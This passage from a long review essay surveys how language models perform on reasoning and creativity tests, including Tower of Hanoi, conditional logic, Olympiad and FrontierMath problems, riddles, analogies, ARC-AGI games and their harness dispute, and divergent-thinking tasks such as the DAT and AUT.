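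Occasional slips explain more of the decline on larger puzzles. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the five-disc puzzle in 73% of attempts, the seven-disc puzzle in 28%, the eight-disc puzzle in 8%, and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with 12, although the same method solves both.

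Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked the slips directly. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without a mistake. It used a separate call to a fairly small language model for each move, discarded answers that showed warning signs such as bad formatting, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the vote selects the right move with probability

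1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would fail about two times in three. A lead of four votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 99%. The result shows that unreliable steps can produce a reliable deduction. The researchers had decided in advance how to divide the task, so the result isn't evidence that the system could plan.

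Newer models still fail on some puzzles of this kind. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to the sixth on a logic puzzle that the other models mostly failed from the third level on. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

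Utsho and colleagues reasoned that a model following a real method should get worse gradually, so a sharp drop is a sign of pattern matching. But they also approximated the chance of solving a puzzle of *n* steps as *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right, and this predicts a sharp drop even for a model that follows the right method with occasional slips. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence that the models had no single general method. Those results still need careful interpretation, because the Rubik's Cube prompt listed the turns that had scrambled the cube, and a model could solve it by undoing them in reverse order.

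The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is more about whether models can carry out a long series of steps than whether they can devise a method. The method is in many textbooks, so a model that writes a correct program for the puzzle may be remembering one.

### Correct logic and ordinary meaning

In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. So a parent who tells a child "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" has promised nothing about what happens if the child doesn't mow it. Most people still take this to mean that the child won't get the money without mowing. They can understand "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" differently, since the pizza is presumably there whether or not anyone is hungry.

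Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave sentences of both kinds to 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical trials, the "if" part was false (nobody had mown the lawn, or John wasn't hungry). People concluded that there was no payment in more than 88% of the lawn trials and that there was pizza in 57% of the pizza trials, and the researchers counted these answers as correct. Models did much worse than people on these trials, but did as well as people on control questions, where the context stated whether the second part was true.

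Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely followed the logical truth table. They usually drew neither of the expected conclusions, because neither follows from the sentence alone. Eight others, including Meta's Llama 3.3, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama therefore scored 97% on the lawn sentences but only 17% on the pizza sentences. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and the language used made little difference.

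Under formal logic, many of these answers would be marked the other way round. GPT-5 was right not to infer from the parent's words that nobody paid, and most of the people were technically wrong. A model can therefore be more logically accurate than people while interpreting everyday speech less as they do. The human answers are also an uncertain guide for the pizza sentences, since 43% of them didn't match the answer used as the standard.

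The inference that the strict models left out resembles Peirce's abduction. The hypothesis that payment depends on mowing would explain why the parent mentioned the lawn. But the test can't show that the models were unable to make that inference, because the question began "Based on what Mary says", which a model could reasonably treat as an instruction to stick to the literal words. Morosi and colleagues ran the tests in October and November 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of 2026.

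### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write proofs, not just answers. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* describes how AI systems went from a silver-medal score to a claimed perfect score in two years.

| Year | System | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
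| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28/42 | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, two former gold medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 35/42 | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| 2025 | An OpenAI model | 35/42 | Three former Olympiad medallists |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and others | 42/42 claimed | Developers and outside testers such as SignalPilot Labs, but not the coordinators |

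The 2024 systems were specialised. People first translated the problems into formal languages, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language under contest conditions. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the improvement. The 2026 scores are the least certain because no official grader has certified them.

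In 2025 both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. This problem is a good test of whether the systems lacked ideas or only calculating power.

The obvious plan is to leave a diagonal uncovered. The squares on each side of it form a staircase, and covering both staircases takes 2 × 2,025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. On grids with sides of one, two or three squares, no arrangement uses fewer tiles than this one. On a 4 by 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but five are enough: a 2 by 2 tile in the centre and four 1 by 2 tiles around it, like the sails of a windmill. Each row and column then has one uncovered square, on the edge of the grid.

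A larger version of the windmill reduces the total for the full grid to 2,112 tiles. A solver also has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. One proof uses a theorem by Paul Erdős and George Szekeres about rising and falling sequences of numbers, which has no obvious connection to tiles.

The problem needed an idea, like the mutilated chessboard, but calculation could have helped. A program that tried every arrangement on a 4 by 4 grid would have shown that the diagonal isn't always best. Finding the general pattern and the proof by calculation alone would have been much harder.

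The 2025 systems' failure on one Olympiad problem is weak evidence that they lacked ideas in particular. Almost all the students missed the same problem, and the other five needed ideas too, because Olympiad organisers try to choose problems that routine methods won't solve. If the perfect scores of 2026 hold up, they will count for more, because the problems were new and the models could not have memorised them.

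### FrontierMath and steps that nobody sees

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics. FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes much more advanced material. Professional mathematicians wrote the research-level problems in its hardest section, Tier 4. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so nobody has to read a proof to score it.

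The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

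The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 introduced in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The wider update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 58% rather than 5%. OpenAI's involvement is a more serious concern. The company funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, which makes contamination harder to rule out for its own models.

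As with the mutilated chessboard, a correct answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. In the Olympiad tiling problem, an answer of 4,048 would suggest that the model had used the diagonal arrangement. An answer of 2,112 could come from the windmill and a full proof, from a search of small grids and a lucky guess at the pattern, or from memory, now that the solution is public. Test writers can make guessing harder by choosing problems where the obvious method gives a wrong answer and the right answer is a long, irregular number. A model could still recall that number or find it by brute-force search.

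A written proof is more informative than a final answer because graders can find the step that did not come from a standard method. The idea behind that step is still usually only P-creative in Boden's sense, meaning new to the model. The examiner normally had a solution before the test began and had already found a question worth asking.

Examiners could test whether a model can find the idea a problem requires, and not only apply it, by setting the same unpublished problem with and without a hint. If a model solved a new tiling problem only when the prompt mentioned the theorem it needed, it would be able to apply the theorem but not recognize that it was relevant. Doing equally well without the hint would mean the model had made that connection itself.

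## Tests on riddles, analogies and unfamiliar rules

Some puzzles have one right answer but no standard method for finding it. A riddle may depend on an unusual reading of a single word, and a grid puzzle on a rule that its author made up. Researchers can mark the answers objectively, but the solver has to think of the reading or rule without being given it.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used 30 pairs of questions. Each pair has a genuine riddle from the internet and a "riddle riddle", which has almost the same wording but a plain answer. An example of such a riddle is how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If the wording is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain.

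In the original of another pair of riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people. A solver who still answers that one of them is a grandfather has missed the change.

In one experiment, nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 questions ten times each. In the other, 100 adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered questions.

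| | Genuine riddles | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: used an inventive reading | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: used an inventive reading | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Models and people tended to make opposite mistakes. In 90.8% of their errors on altered questions, models invented a trick that wasn't there. People more often missed a real trick, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from taking the question literally. Across all questions, models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, so a combined score would have hidden this difference in their errors.

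Memory probably explains much of the models' success on the genuine riddles. The researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly.

However, looking for a trick is a reasonable response to the wording, because someone who asks "How is this possible?" normally thinks that something needs explaining. Each person saw a mixture of riddles and plain questions, so people could learn during the test that some questions had no trick. The models got every question on its own and had no such chance. They also answered without an extended reasoning mode and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the results concern quick answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro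 took most of the altered questions literally and got 91% right overall, so the weakness varies a lot between models.

The experiments don't show whether a model can find a trick it has never read, because the famous riddles may only require memory and the altered questions have no trick to find. Researchers could test this by adding newly written riddles that have tricks.

### Insight and brute force

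Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, examined how models reached their answers. They collected 478 hard brainteasers in mathematics and logic from the puzzle website Braingle, and classified each solution by whether it used brute force, which means trying possibilities until one fits. They call a solution creative if it depends on an insight, such as noticing a pattern, reframing the problem or finding a shortcut.

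In one of the puzzles, the solver must find a six-digit number. Following a long clue, the solver adds the number to five rearrangements of it, such as the number with its first digit moved to the end or with its two halves swapped. The first and last digits of the total must match the last two digits of the original number, in either order.

OpenAI's o3 left this clue until the end, when it already had a list of candidates. It checked the candidate 416723 by writing out all six numbers and adding them:

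416723 + 167234 + 341672 + 723416 + 672341 + 234167 = 2555553

The total starts with 2 and ends with 3, so the candidate passes.

The human solution starts with this clue and needs no long addition. The six numbers are all the rotations of one number, so every column contains each digit once and adds up to the digit sum. The total is therefore 111,111 times the digit sum. Here the digit sum is 23, so the total is 2,555,553. Another clue requires the last two digits, X and Y, to form the digit sum. The long clue then means only that X + Y is less than 10, because otherwise a carry would change the first digit of the total.

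When simply asked to work step by step, o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics problems and 68.4% of the logic problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 66.8% and 44.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.0% and 49.2%, and the smallest model tested 17.2% and 4.0%. All seven models solved a sizeable share of the problems without brute force, but all sometimes used it where the human solution didn't. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did this much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest model.

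Han and colleagues also found that a hint raised o3's score in mathematics only from 79.6% to 82.8%, and on the 50 hardest problems the score stayed at 66%. Either a missing idea was not the main obstacle on those problems, or the hints didn't contain the right idea.

Models used brute force less when the prompt discouraged guesswork, so they had sometimes used it when they didn't need to. But they used it more on problems whose human solutions they couldn't summarise accurately, which suggests that some of the insights were beyond their ability.

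These classifications should be treated with some caution because o3 made them, including those of its own solutions. The researchers checked its marking of right and wrong answers on 20 examples per model and found no mistakes, but creativity is harder to judge because a step can look insightful without helping to solve the problem. On 30 of the hardest problems, o3 counted an average of 4.0 creative steps in DeepSeek-V3's solutions and 2.0 in its own, although far more of its own solutions were correct.

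### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Suppose that *abcd* changes to *abce*. How should *ijkl* change? The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is *ijkm*.

Now suppose the problem comes with its own alphabet, in which *m* and *r* have swapped places:

a b c d e f g h i j k l r n o p q m s t u v w x y z

The last letter of *abcd* still moves one place, but *r* now follows *l*, so *ijkl* becomes *ijkr*. A solver who answers *ijkm* has used the ordinary alphabet.

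In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tested, including problems with letter strings. Critics suspected that the model depended on familiar material. *Response: Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with a shuffled alphabet and with sequences that moved two letters at a time instead of one, and GPT-3 did worse.

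In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell altered the alphabet used in letter analogies, either moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. GPT models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, but their scores on the analogies fell. People did about as well on most of the altered problems as on the originals, according to the University of Amsterdam, where Lewis works. In a test with stories, GPT-4 tended to choose whichever answer came first, while the order made no difference to people.

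Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They let GPT-4 run code to count positions in the shuffled alphabet, and its score rose to roughly the human level. They concluded that GPT-4 had trouble with counting rather than analogy.

Their explanation is plausible for letter strings, since GPT-4 had to work out the relation before it could write useful code. It doesn't explain why the order of the stories mattered. Both sides tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, and nobody seems to have published results on the shuffled alphabets for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

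Even a perfect score would not show that a solver can find what to compare, which is an important part of analogy, because the problem already puts the two strings next to each other. In Farmer's example of identity abduction, by contrast, the model had to propose that gravitational waves and the mapping of mass were related.

### Rules inferred from a few grids

More recent models have taken the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks where the solver's grid is exactly right.

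Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that removes everything except the largest shape. If the largest shape is red in all the puzzle's examples, "keep the red shape" fits just as well, so the solver has to judge which rule its author probably meant.

Version 2 has the same format, but its tasks often combine several rules. People take about 30 seconds on an average task in version 1 and 300 seconds in version 2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The best language model score on version 2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

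ARC Prize describes the tasks as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that a version 2 task qualified if at least two of the about nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. On version 1, crowd-workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. The best models may therefore have overtaken the average person well before they approached 100%.

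### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, a key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

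The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median among the people who completed it, *h*, and the model's count, *a*. The model's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%, though to save money ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number. Thinking between moves is free.

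Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matched human efficiency on the easy first level of every such game, and got no further, would score 6.7%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

That number depends a little on the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model in March, when ARC Prize was comparing models with the second-best of ten people. Either way, the model had learned almost nothing about the games.

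In May, ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong. In the painting game, Opus had discovered by its sixth move what the rotating and pouring keys did, but it never worked out how to use them together to copy the picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, the same kind of mistake as adding a grandfather to a plain question about fish. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result.

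Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning.

### The harness dispute

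OpenAI objected that the test had underrated GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and attempts, discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, against 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold rise, not a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

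ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict about harnesses. In its own trials, researchers who had seen a few of the games built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the people who designed the harness. In his response to OpenAI, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but distinguished them from harnesses built for the test.

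ARC Prize now publishes two scores. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own system for preserving a model's reasoning and condensing its history. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter in September 2026.

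Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported later scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead on the Standard harness, and a newer version of Astra had reached 100% with the adapter. The right-hand column of the table gives OpenAI's own figure for Sol.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
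| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Compared like for like, scores rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison.

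The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, however. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking on the previous move, and the adapter gives Astra a similar memory without telling it anything about the games. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% when it used the adapter. So its lower scores on the Standard harness probably came more from losing track of what it had worked out than from being unable to work out the rules. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

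### Practice on similar puzzles

A common objection to these scores is that developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles. The usual reply is that ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles secret, which protects against memorised answers but doesn't stop developers from training models on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, perhaps millions of times.

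ARC Prize itself believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. The model receives the grids as numbers. In one test, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so it must have learned the colour code from its training data.

A system built specially for these tests can also score highly on private tasks even if its ability is very narrow. Cognizant trained a tiny model solely on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks but only about 17% of version 2's. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's purpose-built system scored 91.25% on version 2's private tasks in the 2026 competition.

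Practising on the public games should help a model less in version 3 than it did in earlier versions. Only 25 games are public, compared with 110 private ones, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different rules. It also checked that no short program could solve two of the games at once. Practice could still teach a model to explore, test its guesses and recover from mistakes.

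The most useful check is a different test that developers haven't aimed at. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two other leading models. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Witness is only one small benchmark, though, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

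The held-back games make it hard to explain the recent scores as memorization. Models have become much better at working out the rules of small unfamiliar games, but the Witness results give some reason to doubt that they have improved as much at other kinds of games.

### Is finding a hidden rule creative?

Working out an ARC rule is abduction in the sense used here, because the solver infers a hypothesis that would explain the examples it has seen. The task also avoids the weakness that Frankfurt's objection exposes in multiple-choice tests, because the solver gets no list of possible rules and has to think of the right one before it can assess it. If the rule is new to the solver, finding it is a small act of P-creativity.

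But it is a much easier kind of abduction than Einstein's. The solver knows that a rule exists, that somebody considered it fair, and that it involves only simple ideas such as shapes, symmetry, gravity and objects with goals. In version 3, finishing the level also confirms that the player's theory is correct. Einstein had none of these assurances when he was looking for a better theory of gravity, because nobody had set the problem with an answer in mind.

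In Boden's terms, the solver explores a space that the designers built and doesn't have to change its rules. A model could score 100% without introducing any concept the designers lacked. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, planned for early 2027, to test for what it calls the "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

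## Tests of divergent thinking and the variety of ideas

Tests of divergent thinking use open questions, unlike riddles and grid puzzles, which have one right answer. Researchers score the answers by how unusual or varied they are. Very large numbers of people and many models have taken these tests.

### Unusual uses and unrelated words

In the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which Guilford helped to develop, people think of unusual uses for a common object. Building a house is an ordinary use for a brick, and holding down papers is slightly less ordinary. Scorers can count the uses or the different kinds of use, or rate how original each use is. Human raters are slow and often disagree, so many researchers now use software trained on human ratings.

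The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no raters. People write down ten nouns as different from each other as possible, avoiding names and technical terms. Software represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the words it tends to appear near. If embeddings are treated as arrows, the semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

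The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, times 100. Suppose a list had only three words, and the distances between its three pairs were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average would be 0.8, so the list would score 80. In the real test, the software uses the first seven valid words of the ten, which form 21 pairs. A misspelling or two therefore doesn't spoil the result. Most people score between 50 and 100.

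Doing the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) at least resembles coming up with ideas. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) measures only how far apart words are in meaning, so it captures novelty but not value, and the standard definition of creativity requires both.

### Models and the average person

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people with those of a range of models. The people came from five English-speaking countries and were split equally between men and women and among five age groups. Each model took the test 500 times, each time in a new conversation, with nearly the same instructions people get. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Google's GeminiPro matched it, and several other models scored below it.

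The researchers then looked at more models, released up to June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) expresses such differences as multiples of the typical spread of scores. By that measure, GPT-4 was 0.52 above the average person and 0.88 below the average of the top half.

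If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the top half is higher than about 79% of people's scores, and the average of the top tenth is higher than about 96%. The comparison slightly favours people, because someone can reach the top tenth partly through a lucky list and would probably score a little lower on a second attempt, while the model's figure is an average over hundreds of attempts. Retesting the top scorers would show how large this effect is.

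Dawei Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *A large-scale comparison of divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). They compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses, and people scored slightly higher on average. According to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in HKU Bulletin, a magazine from Wang's university, both averages were about 79. Human scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and model scores only from about 70 to 85.

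These results are compatible because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reported that the best models beat the average person, while Wang and colleagues averaged over the responses of many models. The human samples also differed. Wang's participants came from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia, whereas Bellemare-Pepin's 100,000 participants had found the test's website through news stories, social media or friends, so they may have been unusually interested in creativity.

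The settings also matter, especially the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At the highest temperature that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried, GPT-4 averaged 85.6 and beat 72% of people. But in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) had GPT-4 always choose the most likely word, and it beat 96% of the people in their comparison. David Cropley put GPT-4 at about the 83rd percentile in 2023. Because people and models have such close averages, choices like these can decide which of them scores higher.

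The difference between models and people on the AUT depends heavily on how many answers researchers collect. Someone who lists 50 uses for a brick is more likely to include a good one than someone who lists five, and a model can keep listing uses indefinitely. Huang and colleagues compare two ways of controlling for this. In one study, researchers told the model in advance how many answers to give, and it had a moderate advantage over people. In another, GPT-4 gave as many answers as it could, and researchers then cut its list to match the number given by each of 151 people. Its advantage there was several times larger. The two studies also used different scoring methods and participants, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

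### Random words

A program can get an excellent DAT score by choosing nouns at random. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Kumiko Nakajima and two co-authors drew ten random nouns from an electronic dictionary 500 times, and none of the models they tested beat these lists at any temperature. They used newer embeddings than the standard test uses, because the standard ones tend to exaggerate the distances between rare words. Models mostly scored higher when the prompt told them to maximise their DAT score.

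The DAT can still be useful for people, because they can't easily pick words at random from everything they know. They think of "cat", then "dog", and have to make an effort to get away from animals. The test may measure how well they do that, but a model could reach a high score in some other way.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked whether the models were just listing arbitrary words. Every model scored lower when the prompt was only "make a list of 10 words" than it did with the DAT instructions. So the models were following the instructions, but this result doesn't show that following them takes creativity.

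Nakajima and her co-authors also required the list to fit a cue, so that random words would fail. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller, faster models generally gave more varied lists, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. The researchers suspect that the training of larger models makes their answers more conventional, but they didn't test this.

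### Whether models have peaked

*Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) reports the results of giving both tests to 14 models in late February and early March 2025. It found no evidence that models had become more creative in the previous 18 to 24 months. On the DAT, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 77.3, whereas other researchers had measured 84.6 for GPT-4 in 2023. On the AUT, GPT-4o's originality was slightly higher than GPT-4's had been, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

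The fall on the DAT is weak evidence of a general peak. GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, and the researchers compared it with results that other teams had obtained. The pattern looks more like a plateau, since Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early Grok model each beat more than 80% of people on average, about where Cropley had placed GPT-4. To show a peak, researchers would have to give the same prompt to several generations of models from the same developer.

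Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, including the 2026 releases GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. The average score for 26,585 people was 80.9. Averages calculated from the published regression are about 77 for the five OpenAI models, 79 for the two Claude models, 75 for the two versions of DeepSeek V4 and 83 for the Chinese model Kimi 2.6. Some of the OpenAI models are several years old, and the researchers scored all ten words, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with those from other studies. Still, they show no jump like the one in mathematics or ARC-AGI over the same period.

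Zhuo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models do better. They measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. For the OpenAI models, their fitted curve is

score = 66.80 + 11.37*x* − 2.87*x*²,

where *x* is the logarithm (base 10) of the number of parameters in billions. The score rises quickly at first, flattens, and reaches its highest point at about 100 billion parameters. After that the curve goes down, which is worse than the "diminishing returns" in the title.

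But the downturn may not be real. A curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere, even if the true scores only level off. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers used estimates, such as a trillion parameters for GPT-5.4. The smallest model had only 14 million parameters, and models that small can barely follow instructions. The flattening is better supported, since it remained when the researchers left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Scores for writing film plots also flattened.

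### How much one model varies

Haase and colleagues also ran the DAT 100 times on each model with the same prompt. Across all the models, individual lists ranged from the 0.2nd to the 99.8th percentile of human scores. Even GPT-4.5, one of the stronger models, scored below the human average in 6 of its 100 attempts. Testing a model only once can therefore give a misleading picture of how it usually performs.

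This is consistent with Wang's finding that model scores fall in a narrow range, because percentiles exaggerate small differences near the middle. Human scores in Zhuo's sample had a typical spread of 6.6 points, so scoring three points above average raises a list from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. GPT-4o's scores had a typical spread of only 2.9 points, which is less than the human spread but enough to change its percentile substantially.

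The prompt also affected the results. Naming the DAT in the instructions raised the average from the 53rd percentile to the 60th, although one small DeepSeek model did worse. Asking for creative uses rather than practical ones raised the average AUT result from the 63rd percentile to the 71st.

All 14 models beat the average person on the AUT, but they rarely gave very original answers. Only 3 of their 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the level of the top 10% of human responses. The human comparison group had only 151 people, so the exact cutoff for the top 10% is uncertain, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the models' shortfall.

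### The same ideas again and again

The DAT measures how different the words are within one list, so a model could get an excellent score every time by repeating one excellent list.

The models in these studies came fairly close to doing that. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, according to Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues. Its successor GPT-4 Turbo used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. In random samples of 1,000 words, Wang and colleagues found an average of 577 different words in the human samples and 181 in the model samples. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less.

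This doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less varied than a single person. The researchers compared hundreds of answers from one model with answers from hundreds of different people, and the model couldn't remember its earlier answers. A person who forgot each attempt might also keep coming back to "car". But a crowd is the right comparison for judging the effect on society, because millions of people now ask the same few models their questions.

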